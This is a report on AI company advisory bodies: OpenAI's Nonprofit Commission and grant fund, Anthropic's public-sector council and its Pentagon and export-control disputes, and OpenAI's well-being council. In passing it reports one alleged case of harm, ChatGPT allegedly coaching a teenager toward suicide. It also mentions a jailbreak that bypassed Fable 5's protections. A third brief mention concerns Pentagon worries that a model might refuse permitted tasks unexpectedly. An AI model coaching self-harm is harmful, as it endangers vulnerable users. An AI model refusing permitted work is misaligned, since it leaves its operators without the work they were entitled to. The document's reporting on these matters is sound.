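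Applications to the People-First AI Fund opened in September 2025. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, nearly 3,000 organisations applied, and in December 208 of them received a total of $40.5 million, an average of roughly $195,000 each. Recipients could spend the money as they wished, which fits the commissioners' complaint that funders make charities perform for their grants. The fund's remaining $9.5 million went mostly to health organisations, including one that helps patients clear medical debts and another that looks for new uses for existing drugs.

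The fund differs from the commission's proposal in its timing and, above all, its focus on AI. The first grants came five months after the report, which is slow for emergency funding. Organisations did not need experience with AI, but in the first round OpenAI was "particularly interested" in creative uses of it, and applicants in 2026 had to show a genuine interest in exploring it. The commissioners had wanted money for organisations in trouble whether or not they cared about AI, and also suggested paying for public parks and other places kept free of it. Zingale told the Associated Press that OpenAI needed to spend some of its resources on "human to human activities", such as theatre and art.

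The second round, another $50 million in 2026, followed the commission's report more closely. It had categories for community arts organisations and local journalism, and it admitted some community foundations that pass money on to smaller groups, a type of partner the commission had recommended. The OpenAI Foundation also said applicants could use any company's AI tools without affecting their chances. That weakens the suspicion that the fund exists to find customers for ChatGPT, although getting nonprofits to use AI probably helps OpenAI a little. The OpenAI Foundation had named the 2026 recipients by the autumn.

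These sums are small relative to the Foundation's wealth. The first $50 million was 0.2 percent of its $25 billion commitment, and WTOP noted in March 2026 that the Foundation had given no time frame for that commitment. The commission's first priority had been to close gaps in economic opportunity through retraining, worker-owned businesses and perhaps an "AI dividend" for a region where automation had displaced workers. In March the Foundation included jobs among the areas that would share at least $1 billion over the following year. By October 2026, its home page listed three priority programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Jobs did not have a separate programme, though the Foundation may be funding work on them under another heading.

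In August 2026, Makanju announced in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* a $100 million grant for a health coalition that will use AI to find and treat people with hepatitis C, starting in four states. The commissioners had written about a hepatitis C project in their report, but they described it as one OpenAI's staff were already working on with a health system, so the commissioners seem to have gotten the idea from OpenAI.

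### Public participation

The commissioners wanted ordinary people to help run the nonprofit as well as benefit from it. They proposed regional hubs where local institutions would help set funding priorities, a public record of how people's input had changed decisions, and formal ways to object. They also recommended hiring some staff from the communities that AI might harm most, and limiting those who award grants to fixed terms so that nobody holds that power for too long. Finally, they asked the nonprofit to promise that its executive leaders would always be human. Zingale told the Associated Press that this last proposal was serious and "a sign of the times".

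Participants in the listening sessions complained that organisations often consult people only after making the important decisions. The commissioners took this complaint seriously, and their proposals on participation were more detailed than those on safety or control. They were also more demanding, because a regional hub with a real say over priorities would take some authority away from the Foundation's board, whereas funding community groups would not.

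Makanju wrote that the people closest to a problem should decide what needs solving, and that "shared decision-making" with local organisations should guide the work. This may well shape individual projects, such as the one on hepatitis C. But so far the Foundation does not appear to have given any community body a vote on its budget or strategy, or to have adopted fixed terms for grant staff or the rule about human leaders. The board could easily have adopted that rule in March 2026, when it was looking for an executive director.

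The commission's first recommendation, a binding "People-First Mission and Values Charter", seems not to have been acted on. Under the memorandum with California, the business instead adopted the nonprofit's existing mission and agreed to publish the existing OpenAI Charter.

Critics who had hoped for more public control have not changed their minds. Catherine Bracy runs TechEquity, one of the groups that took part in the commission's consultation. In a statement that the Economic Security Project published after the restructuring, she listed OpenAI's military contracts and its conduct over children's safety, among other things, and asked, "Does that sound like the behavior of a public-interest charity to you?"

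The commissioners ended their report by calling for an independently written public report card on how well OpenAI and its competitors were keeping their promises. It would cover whether OpenAI had adopted the new charter, whether money had reached community groups, and whether communities had gained a real part in governance. The commissioners suggested looking back after a year, which would have been July 2026. Nobody seems to have produced such a report card. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain published its own five indicators for judging whether OpenAI was using its new structure to serve its charitable mission. It has since examined the Foundation's oversight of the business, without an invitation from OpenAI.

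## Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council

In August 2025 Anthropic appointed eleven people to its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, most of them former senators or senior security officials, to help it serve the US government and its allies. Seven months later the Department of Defense declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not allow the military to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In June 2026 a separate government order took two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks. The council's members had experience relevant to both disputes, but there is no public evidence that the council advised Anthropic on either.

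### What Anthropic asked the council to do

Anthropic (2025) announced the Public Sector Council on August 27, 2025. It wanted help in giving the United States and "closely allied democracies" a lasting technological lead, and it gave the council three tasks:

- Find and help develop "high-impact applications" of AI in fields such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research.
- Help Anthropic deepen its partnerships with government.
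- Support the development of industry standards, so that companies compete in a "race to the top" on responsible national security uses.

The first two tasks are about serving the US government as a customer, and by then it was a substantial one. Earlier in 2025 Anthropic had released Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. It advertised that these models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", because intelligence analysts need models that will read secret documents. Anthropic's other federal work, as its chief executive Dario Amodei later listed it, included a two-year, $200 million agreement to build prototypes for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had awarded the agreement in July 2025. Anthropic had also offered Claude to the whole federal government for $1. Claude was running on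 classified networks through partners such as the software company Palantir, and at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons.

Only the third task could have led the council to discuss limits on what the government does with Claude. A standard might require a human to approve every strike that an AI system proposes, or it might only specify how a contractor stores classified files. Anthropic did not say which kind it meant. New India Abroad reported that the council would shape standards for "security, ethics and compliance", but Anthropic's description of the tasks does not mention ethics, though it does use the word "responsible".

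Anthropic did not ask the council which government uses it should refuse, though that became the most important question in its dealings with the Pentagon. The members could still have raised the subject themselves, as OpenAI's commissioners did with nonprofit control. But Anthropic did not ask them for a report, and it does not appear to have disclosed how often they meet, what they are allowed to see or whether it pays them.

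### The eleven members

Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* reprinted the full list of members with their former offices. By background, they were:

- **Congress.** Roy Blunt, a Republican, was a senator for Missouri, served on the Senate's intelligence committee and chaired the Senate Republican Policy Committee. Jon Tester, a Democrat, was a senator for Montana and chaired the subcommittee that oversees some $800 billion in defence and intelligence spending. Josh Hodges was national security adviser to the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and worked on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. Mike Kuiken was national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate.
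- **Defence and foreign policy.** Patrick Shanahan was deputy secretary and then acting secretary of defense in Trump's first term, after three decades at Boeing. Richard Fontaine, the trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, was a foreign policy adviser to the late Republican senator John McCain.
- **Intelligence and cybersecurity.** David Cohen was deputy director of the CIA and, before that, the Treasury official in charge of terrorism and financial intelligence. Dave Luber spent 38 years as a civil servant. He directed cybersecurity at the National Security Agency and was executive director of US Cyber Command, the military's organisation for fighting in computer networks.
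- **Nuclear weapons and energy.** Lisa Gordon-Hagerty ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, in Trump's first term. Jill Hruby held the same job under Joe Biden and had earlier directed Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory.
- **Justice.** Christopher Fonzone headed the Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows it to do. He had also been the top lawyer for the country's intelligence agencies under Biden and a White House lawyer under Barack Obama.

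Anthropic called the group bipartisan, and its members' backgrounds were almost evenly split between the parties. Blunt, Hodges, Shanahan, Fontaine and Gordon-Hagerty had served as Republicans, worked for one or held office in a Republican administration. Tester, Kuiken, Cohen, Hruby and Fonzone had similar ties to Democrats. Luber was a career official. Anthropic had clearly taken care to include people with ties to both parties, though working for a president or senator does not prove party membership.

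The members' backgrounds also closely match Anthropic's customers. Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby had both run the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Lawrence Livermore, a lab that was already using Claude. Cohen and Luber knew the intelligence agencies for which Anthropic had built Claude Gov, and Shanahan had helped run the Defense Department, which had just awarded Anthropic $200 million.

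Almost all the members were known for their work in government, and none came from AI research or a civil liberties group. Fonzone had spent years on the legal limits of government power and Hruby had worked on arms control, so some members had thought about restraint, but they had done so as officials. A campaigner against surveillance would have started from different assumptions about how far to trust the agencies, and a soldier who had seen an automated system pick the wrong target might have too.

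### The members' other interests

When Anthropic announced the council, it listed the members' other posts, which showed that several had commercial interests close to its own. Blunt sat on the boards of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company, and Tenet Healthcare, a hospital group. He was also chairman of Leadership Strategies at HB Strategies, a government-affairs firm. Shanahan was chief executive of Spirit AeroSystems, which makes large sections of aircraft, and a director of two military suppliers: Leidos, a big technology services company, and CAE, which makes flight simulators. Gordon-Hagerty was chief executive of Wolverine Global. Hodges was a senior executive at VEON, a telecommunications group.

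The rest mostly worked in universities, the media and policy institutes. Cohen taught at Yale, and Tester was a political analyst for the television channel MSNBC. Kuiken was a fellow at the Hoover Institution and advised the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national power.

Leidos and Nightwing serve some of the agencies that Anthropic wants as customers, so either company could be Anthropic's partner, client or competitor. If Anthropic asked Shanahan which military tasks Claude should take on next, his answer could affect Leidos, to which he owed a duty as a director. Anthropic may well require members to declare such interests, but it does not seem to have published rules for the council.

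Kuiken and Hodges had a different sort of conflict. Both advised Anthropic while serving on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. AI companies have a strong interest in what Congress does about Chinese access to chips and models. Nothing suggests that either man used one position to favour the other, and Congress presumably appoints such people because they know the field.

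The former officials' contacts are valuable, though the law restricts how some of them can use them. A former senator may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office. Tester left in January 2025, so he could not lawfully lobby his former colleagues on Anthropic's behalf before 2027. He could still advise Anthropic on which of them to approach and which arguments would appeal to them.

### Richard Fontaine's two positions

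Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and was already one of Anthropic's trustees when he joined the council. In announcing his appointment to the Trust, Anthropic cited his time at the National Security Council, at the State Department and on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, said Fontaine's experience would help guide the company as more powerful AI affects global security.

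Fontaine's two positions call for different kinds of independence. As a trustee, he helps choose most of the directors who oversee management, while on the council he helps management find uses for Claude in government. If the directors had to decide whether a military contract was consistent with Anthropic's mission, Fontaine might already have helped the company win that contract, which would make it harder for him to judge their decision impartially.

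The arrangement has some advantages. A trustee who sees the government business up close may notice trouble before the other trustees do. Access to information has been a weakness of such bodies elsewhere, as shown by the doubts about what OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee knew of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also expects the Trust to advise the board and leadership as well as select directors. Like the other trustees, Fontaine has no shares that would rise in value with a Pentagon contract.

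Whether the council pays its members therefore matters more for Fontaine than for the other ten. Even a small fee from management would be in tension with a trustee's independence. Anthropic could remove most of the difficulty by publishing the terms and having Fontaine recuse himself from the Trust's decisions on matters he had advised on.

Critics on the left have focused on Fontaine's role as a trustee. In Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), Jacob Davis notes that Fontaine is also North American executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private club of senior politicians, executives and academics. Davis sees the appointment as a sign that Anthropic, the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good) and the national security establishment are growing closer together. He argues that the choice of trustees shows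 whom Anthropic considers competent to judge humanity's interests.

That is a fair observation about the range of opinion among the trustees, but the security establishment is not one body. By the time the article appeared, in November 2026, Anthropic had spent most of the year in court against the Pentagon. Fontaine and the council connect Anthropic to people who used to run the national security agencies and may run them again, but they may have no influence with the agencies' current leaders.

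### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating in late 2025 over how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons.

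"All lawful purposes" is a broader request than it may sound, because the law allows a good deal. Suppose an agency legally buys location records from data brokers and asks Claude to work out which of a million Americans attend protests. Anthropic could object immediately under its own terms, but under the Pentagon's it could not object unless a court found the practice unlawful. Fonzone, formerly the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, would have been an obvious person to ask how realistic such a case was.

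According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Pentagon officials replied that the military had to make its own national security decisions. They also feared that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation.

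That last concern is serious, but it does not quite address Anthropic's request. If a contract rules out two uses, commanders know in advance what they cannot do. The concern is that a model might refuse something unexpectedly, which could happen under any contract. The two problems overlap if Anthropic trains Claude to avoid the forbidden uses and Claude then mistakes a permitted task for one of them.

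As the talks broke down, Anthropic said publicly that it strongly preferred to keep serving the military "with our two requested safeguards in place". The company also promised that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, it would help the department move to another supplier without disrupting operations.

In March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Trump ordered the whole government to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts, one for each designation, and told them that the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in business.

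The two courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its views. She also found that the government had denied Anthropic the process that the Fifth Amendment requires before such a penalty, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026).

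Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who had led the Pentagon's negotiations, responded that the label still applied, the Milwaukee Sun reported in early September in *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. That was true of the designation under the other law, which a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld by two votes to one on September 25. Reuters reported that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to allow the two uses, and that it rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

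The surviving designation restricts the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers because Lin blocked the wider order. If Shanahan was still a director of Leidos in 2026, the dispute made his potential conflict of interest an actual one, because Leidos had to keep Claude out of its Pentagon work while he was advising Anthropic.

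Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse bases this prediction on a small sample, the three major cases since 2018 in which the same court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

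### The export-control order of June 2026

The second dispute was much shorter and concerned Anthropic's own safeguards. In early June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a group of companies it had vetted. Both are good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, which helps defenders and attackers alike. Fable 5 had additional protections that transferred a conversation to an older model when the user appeared to intend harm.

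On June 12, the Trump administration placed both models under export controls, the rules that govern the sale of weapons and other sensitive technology abroad, and Anthropic shut off access that night. Masnick (2026) reported on the technology site Techdirt that the controls were prompted by a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's protections. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government to it. Anthropic and the administration settled the matter at the end of the month, and access resumed on July 1.

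The government was now complaining that Anthropic's protections were too weak, three months after the Pentagon had punished the company for insisting on protections at all. The new complaint concerned what strangers could do with a model, and the Pentagon's concerned what the military could do with one, so the two don't contradict each other as much as they seem to. Still, it must have been hard for Anthropic to know what would satisfy the government. Luber had directed cybersecurity at the National Security Agency until recently and would have known how its experts judge whether a newly discovered weakness is an emergency, but nobody has reported whether Anthropic called him.

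More than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter urging the administration to release the models (Kelley, 2026, *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*). They argued that the order hurt the United States in international competition and that defenders needed the models to patch their networks. Both arguments are close to the council's stated purpose of keeping a technological lead, but the council does not appear to have made them publicly.

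### Whether the council took part

The best evidence about the Pentagon talks is a set of emails that a court released at the end of June 2026. In *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart*, Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban (2026) describe a long, direct exchange between Amodei and Michael. Michael wrote to check in on January 14, after weeks of delay partly due to Amodei's illness in December. In *Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) concluded from the same emails that the two men disagreed about guardrails, not about access to the models.

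Reports on the emails do not mention any council member acting as a go-between. This is some evidence that none did, because a former acting secretary of defense carrying messages between the two sides would have been news. It is much weaker evidence that no member advised Amodei privately, since Shanahan or Fonzone could have spoken to him before every reply without it showing in his exchange with Michael. CDR Salamander, a blogger on naval affairs, complained in August that there were few first-hand accounts from either side and that many second-hand accounts conflicted.

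In October, Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary who is not on the council, joined other former national security officials in publicly backing Anthropic. They urged the appeals court to rehear the case, as Law360 reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Some council members may have signed this filing or the June letter. Their signatures would show that they publicly supported the company, but not whether they had influenced its decisions.

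The council as a body has issued no known statement on either dispute, and Anthropic has not credited it with any part in them. Members may have had good reasons to keep quiet. Some sit on the boards of defence contractors, others might want to serve in government again, and lawyers would advise almost anyone connected with the company to say nothing during the two lawsuits.

Anthropic's choices in 2026 suggest that it did not rely on the council to repair its relations with Washington. In July it hired Teresa Carlson, who had long experience selling technology to the federal government, as global head of public sector (Petersen, 2026, *Teresa Carlson Joins Anthropic as Public Sector Head*). In August Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved from the Trust to the new post of chief global affairs officer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, connected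 that appointment to the blacklisting and the fights over export controls. By October the company was also recruiting for a programme to explain AI policy to presidential candidates of both parties before the 2028 election (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*).

An undated job advertisement, Anthropic's *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)*, shows that employees now do much of the council's original work. The person hired will build relationships with senior military and intelligence leaders, help agencies fit AI into their work, and tell Anthropic's product planners what customers want. These duties cover most of the council's first two tasks. Employees do this work every day, with sales targets, and a part-time adviser could add at most an introduction or a warning.

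The council's membership does not seem to have changed. In August 2025, Anthropic expected to name more members "in the coming months" as its partnerships with public institutions advanced, but it has since announced no additions or departures. Its Pentagon partnership collapsed about six months later, which may explain the lack of new members. It would also have been odd for anyone with business at the Pentagon to join the council of a blacklisted company.

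### Lobbying asset or source of expertise

When the council was announced, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described it as Anthropic's way of "locking in its place" in a national security sector with plenty of money and high demand for computing power. The timing fits this commercial view, since the $200 million agreement was only a month old. The council's tasks also fit, as does its even split between the parties, which is more useful for keeping access to government after an election than for finding the best people on any one subject.

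Anthropic presented the council as a source of expertise. It wanted practitioners who could tell it where AI would strengthen the United States and its allies. The members know things that an AI company cannot easily learn elsewhere, such as how a nuclear laboratory decides who may see a file, or how an intelligence agency's lawyers interpret a surveillance statute. A company building tools for such institutions will make expensive and perhaps dangerous mistakes without that knowledge.

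Both accounts are probably true. The same conversation with Tester could teach Anthropic how Congress pays for defence technology and help it get some of the money. But in a crisis, a lobbying asset should have protected Anthropic's access to the Pentagon, while a source of expertise should have influenced its products, standards or arguments. Anthropic lost that access, and no such influence is visible.

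In June, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Anthropic has bucked the rules of Trump's Washington. It's cost them* that the company, unlike others in its industry, had neither courted Trump nor hired a "Trump whisperer". Yet three officials from his first administration, Shanahan, Gordon-Hagerty and Hodges, had been on its council for ten months. If Anthropic recruited them for their influence with Trump, it either did not use them or got little from them. Perhaps no adviser could have helped much, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions and only Anthropic's leadership could agree to that.

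The dispute is evidence against the suspicion that a company advised by former generals and spies will gradually give the agencies whatever they want. Anthropic refused to allow these two uses, and says that refusing cost it billions of dollars. The available evidence doesn't justify giving the council credit or blame for this. Its members may have urged Anthropic to hold firm, urged it to compromise, or not been consulted.

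Within its remit, the council might have made the most difference on standards. Anthropic was alone in insisting on its two restrictions, and it could promise the Pentagon a smooth move to another supplier because other suppliers existed. If the main labs had already agreed on a common rule for autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would have gained much less by dropping one of them. Former officials from both parties would have been well suited to draft such a rule and defend it in Washington. No standard that the council helped to write has appeared.

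## OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI: members, remit and early work

OpenAI has disclosed more about its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI than Anthropic has about the Public Sector Council. It announced eight members on October 14, 2025, nearly all of them researchers on mental health, child development or technology. It also said that some of them had already influenced one product, ChatGPT's parental controls. By June 2026 OpenAI listed only six of the eight and has not explained why. It does not appear to have published any of the council's advice in full.

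### The lawsuit and the inquiries

Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life in April 2025. On August 26 his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son in planning his death (Fortune, 2025). Three weeks later his father, Matthew Raine, told a Senate subcommittee that the coaching had gone on for months (Raine, 2025, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*).

On the day of the lawsuit, a psychiatric journal published a study by the research institute RAND on how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude respond to questions about suicide. According to Fortune, the chatbots generally declined to answer the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent with milder ones whose answers could still hurt someone. A company can train a model to refuse the most dangerous questions outright, but responding to the milder ones requires some judgement about who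 is asking and why, and AI engineers have no special training in that.

In September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into several technology companies, including OpenAI. Ammon News' *OpenAI forms expert council to bolster safety measures after FTC inquiry* reported the council's formation in the context of that inquiry. According to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*, 45 state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it had to protect young users. Among them were the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were deciding at the time whether to let the company restructure.

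OpenAI first mentioned the council publicly on September 2, a week after the lawsuit and six weeks before it named any members. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says that OpenAI began convening a council "earlier this year". In October, OpenAI instead described that period as one of informal consultation with many of the experts, before it formalised the group. By either account, the consultations were not simply a response to the lawsuit, though OpenAI did not say in which month they began. The lawsuit may well explain why OpenAI announced the council before it was ready to name the members.

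### The eight original members

The council's first members, with the posts they held or had held, were:

- David Bickham, research director of the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, who studies how social media affects young people's mental health and development.
- Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientific officer of the nonprofit everyone.AI, who studies AI and children's cognitive and emotional development.
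- Munmun De Choudhury, a professor of interactive computing at Georgia Tech, who uses computational methods to study how online technology affects mental health.
- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a professor of psychology at Hunter College and co-founder of Arcade Therapeutics, who designs digital games for mental health.
- Sara Johansen, founder of Stanford University's Digital Mental Health Clinic.
- David Mohr, a professor at Northwestern University, who studies how technology can help prevent and treat depression and anxiety.
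- Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology at Oxford, who studies how social media and video games affect motivation and well-being.
- Robert K. Ross, a public health expert and former paediatrician, who had served on OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission.

The council's members disagreed about chatbots. Belanger (2025) collected their earlier statements in the Ars Technica article *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. Dennis-Tiwary had written in 2024 that using such "highly unreliable and inaccurate technology" among children was "of immense ethical concern". Mohr had told the Wall Street Journal that nobody was close to an AI that could act as a therapist, because there were too many ways for it to go wrong. Cerioli worried that children whose first companions were chatbots that always accommodated them might grow up unable to handle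 contradiction.

Others were more hopeful. De Choudhury thought that for people without human connection, a bond with a machine could be better than none. Johansen saw "great potential" for AI in mental health support, but also new problems of privacy and trust. Przybylski co-wrote a 2023 study disputing the idea that internet access had broadly damaged mental health.

### Remit and meetings

In September OpenAI gave the council a broad remit to advise on "product, research, and policy decisions", help define and measure well-being, set priorities and help design future safeguards. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), published in October, described the council's work mostly in terms of two products, ChatGPT and the video app Sora. The members would advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages.

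Both announcements left the decisions with OpenAI. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," the company wrote in October, and it promised to keep learning from the council and others. OpenAI would therefore also be to blame if a feature its advisers liked went wrong.

The council first met in person the week before the announcement, when members heard about OpenAI's current work and met the teams they would advise. OpenAI also planned regular check-ins on its approach and recurring meetings on particular topics, such as how ChatGPT should behave in sensitive situations. It did not say how often the council would meet, whether members would vote, or whether the company would answer their advice in writing.

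Some of the first discussions were about what well-being is and how ChatGPT might improve people's lives. Belanger took this to mean that OpenAI was initially more interested in benefits than in guardrails. That may be right, but how well-being is defined also matters for safety. Suppose a lonely student talks to ChatGPT for three hours every night. The usual commercial measures would show heavy use, but not whether the student is doing well. OpenAI has to decide what else to measure, such as whether the student still sees friends, and a psychologist could help it choose.

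OpenAI has not said whether council members see users' conversations, test results or internal research, but they do hear about at least some products before launch. In January 2026, OpenAI briefed them on its planned adult mode, a setting for erotic text conversations, and they unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

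### Advice on parental controls

OpenAI has described members' influence in any detail only on parental controls. In October 2025, it reported that individual members had helped it decide which controls to build first and how best to notify parents when a teenager seems to be in distress. Their feedback also shaped the tone of these notifications, so that they would "feel caring and respectful" to teenagers and their families.

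The parental controls had gone live on September 29, two weeks before OpenAI announced the council's members and before its first formal session, so the advice came from individuals during the informal period. In December, OpenAI was less precise. It wrote that it had established the council in October and that the council's work had informed guidance on parental controls and notifications. Readers could easily assume from this that the full council had discussed them before launch.

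OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes controls that become available once a parent and a teenager link their accounts by invitation. The teenager's account automatically gets extra limits on content such as graphic images, violent or sexual roleplay and extreme beauty ideals, and only the parent can switch these limits off. The parent can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its voice mode, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. If the teenager unlinks the accounts, the parent is notified.

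OpenAI has not said which of these the members put first. Its September 2 plan mentioned age-appropriate behaviour rules, alerts, and switches for features "including memory and chat history". At launch, OpenAI added quiet hours and switches for voice and images, but did not list one for chat history. The experts could have suggested some of these changes, but so could the advocacy group Common Sense Media or the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whom OpenAI thanked by name at the launch without mentioning the council.

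A psychologist's advice probably mattered most for the alerts. When ChatGPT's automated systems detect that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. A badly worded message could lead a frightened parent to confront or punish the teenager instead of starting a conversation, and the teenager might then hide the next crisis from both the parent and ChatGPT.

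OpenAI also had to decide how certain the reviewers must be before they contact a parent. If they act on weak signs, some parents will get false alarms and some teenagers will lose the privacy they needed to talk about trouble at home, but if they wait for strong signs, they may be too late. OpenAI wrote that it would rather raise a false alarm than stay silent. It credited unnamed "mental health and teen experts" with helping design the system, but never attributed this choice to the council's members. Belanger noted that, according to OpenAI's page for parents, the company would not always alert them when a teenager stated an intent to self-harm and ChatGPT directed the teenager to outside help.

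The order of the controls and the wording of an alert are real contributions, and the wording could affect what happens in a family during a crisis. Neither required OpenAI to give up anything it wanted to do, and the company says it was already building the controls.

### No specialist in suicide prevention

The most pointed criticism of the council's make-up was that no member specialised in suicide prevention, although OpenAI had announced the council within two months of a lawsuit over a suicide. The omission was more conspicuous because experts in the field had just offered to help. More than two dozen of them, including clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal crises, had signed an open letter to OpenAI in September, according to Ars Technica's *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*. The signatories, who included Christine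 Yu Moutier, chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, wanted OpenAI to consult people who knew what decades of research had shown about prevention.

De Choudhury came closest to the subject. She had worked on a 2023 study of language models in mental health, partly funded by Moutier's foundation, which noted that therapy chatbots then detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time. When a podcast host asked Cerioli in 2024 about an earlier teenage suicide linked to a chatbot, she said that a friend who heard a teenager confide suicidal thoughts would be more likely to involve an adult, whereas a chatbot would need a specific safeguard to notify parents. OpenAI built such a safeguard the following year. Still, knowing how well software detects a crisis, or why children confide in it, is different from knowing how to help someone through a suicidal crisis.

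OpenAI does not seem to have replied to the criticism directly, and Belanger's article includes no response from the company. When it announced the council, OpenAI said it was also working with clinicians in its separate Global Physician Network, whose fields included crisis intervention. That partly answers the concern, since OpenAI could get the expertise without giving such a specialist a seat. The need for that expertise was large, with OpenAI publishing data later that October suggesting that about a million people discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week.

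### Pay, confidentiality and outside ties

OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it pays the members of its Well-Being Council, whereas Meta said it did not pay its four advisers. Belanger described the council's members as experts whom OpenAI had "hired" but gave no terms. OpenAI has not published any confidentiality rules either, so outsiders cannot tell whether members who disagree with a launch may criticise it publicly, either while serving or after resigning.

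The most useful disclosure comes from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Programme on Adolescent Well-Being in the Digital Age*, where Przybylski declared that he sat on OpenAI's council and on a Google advisory group on youth and technology, and that he "donates any profits to charity". This suggests that at least one of his outside roles may have been paid, though not necessarily the one at OpenAI. His declared research funders were public bodies, charities and his own university, Oxford, with no AI company among them.

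Przybylski's two positions also show that a company's advisers may serve its competitors. This is hardly sinister for a researcher on teenagers and technology, and it could help spread good practice. But he could have learned about unreleased products at both companies, which gives each a reason to limit what it shows him.

Dennis-Tiwary's role at Arcade Therapeutics gives her a commercial interest in digital mental health, the field on which she was advising OpenAI. No public record suggests that OpenAI funds any member's research, but OpenAI has not published a register of members' interests, which would be more reliable evidence than a lack of reports.

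### Two names missing from the list

A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's announcement contains six biographies, with Johansen's and Przybylski's missing. OpenAI still dates the page October 14, 2025, and still thanks "this initial group" for its expertise, but does not note that it has edited the list. A new reader would conclude that the council began with six members. The passages Belanger quoted from the original remain almost word for word.

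OpenAI has not announced when either of them left. Przybylski's Oxford page still described him as a current member when its latest news item was from December 18, 2025, so he was probably on the council until at least the end of that year, although universities can be slow to update staff pages.

Johansen had joined OpenAI's staff by August 6, 2026, when the company quoted her as its head of mental health and well-being product policy in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). It did not mention her time on the council, say when it had hired her, or connect the job with her disappearance from the list. Neither OpenAI nor the two former members appear to have given a reason for the changes.

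Like Nat Friedman at Meta, Johansen now works inside the company on the same subjects she once advised it on.

The departures also narrowed the council's expertise. OpenAI had said that when it formalised the group, it looked for people in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. None of the six remaining members' biographies mentions psychiatry, and only Ross's lists a medical degree. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any new members, although the phrase "initial group" implied that it might.

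### Rules for teenagers and alerts for adults

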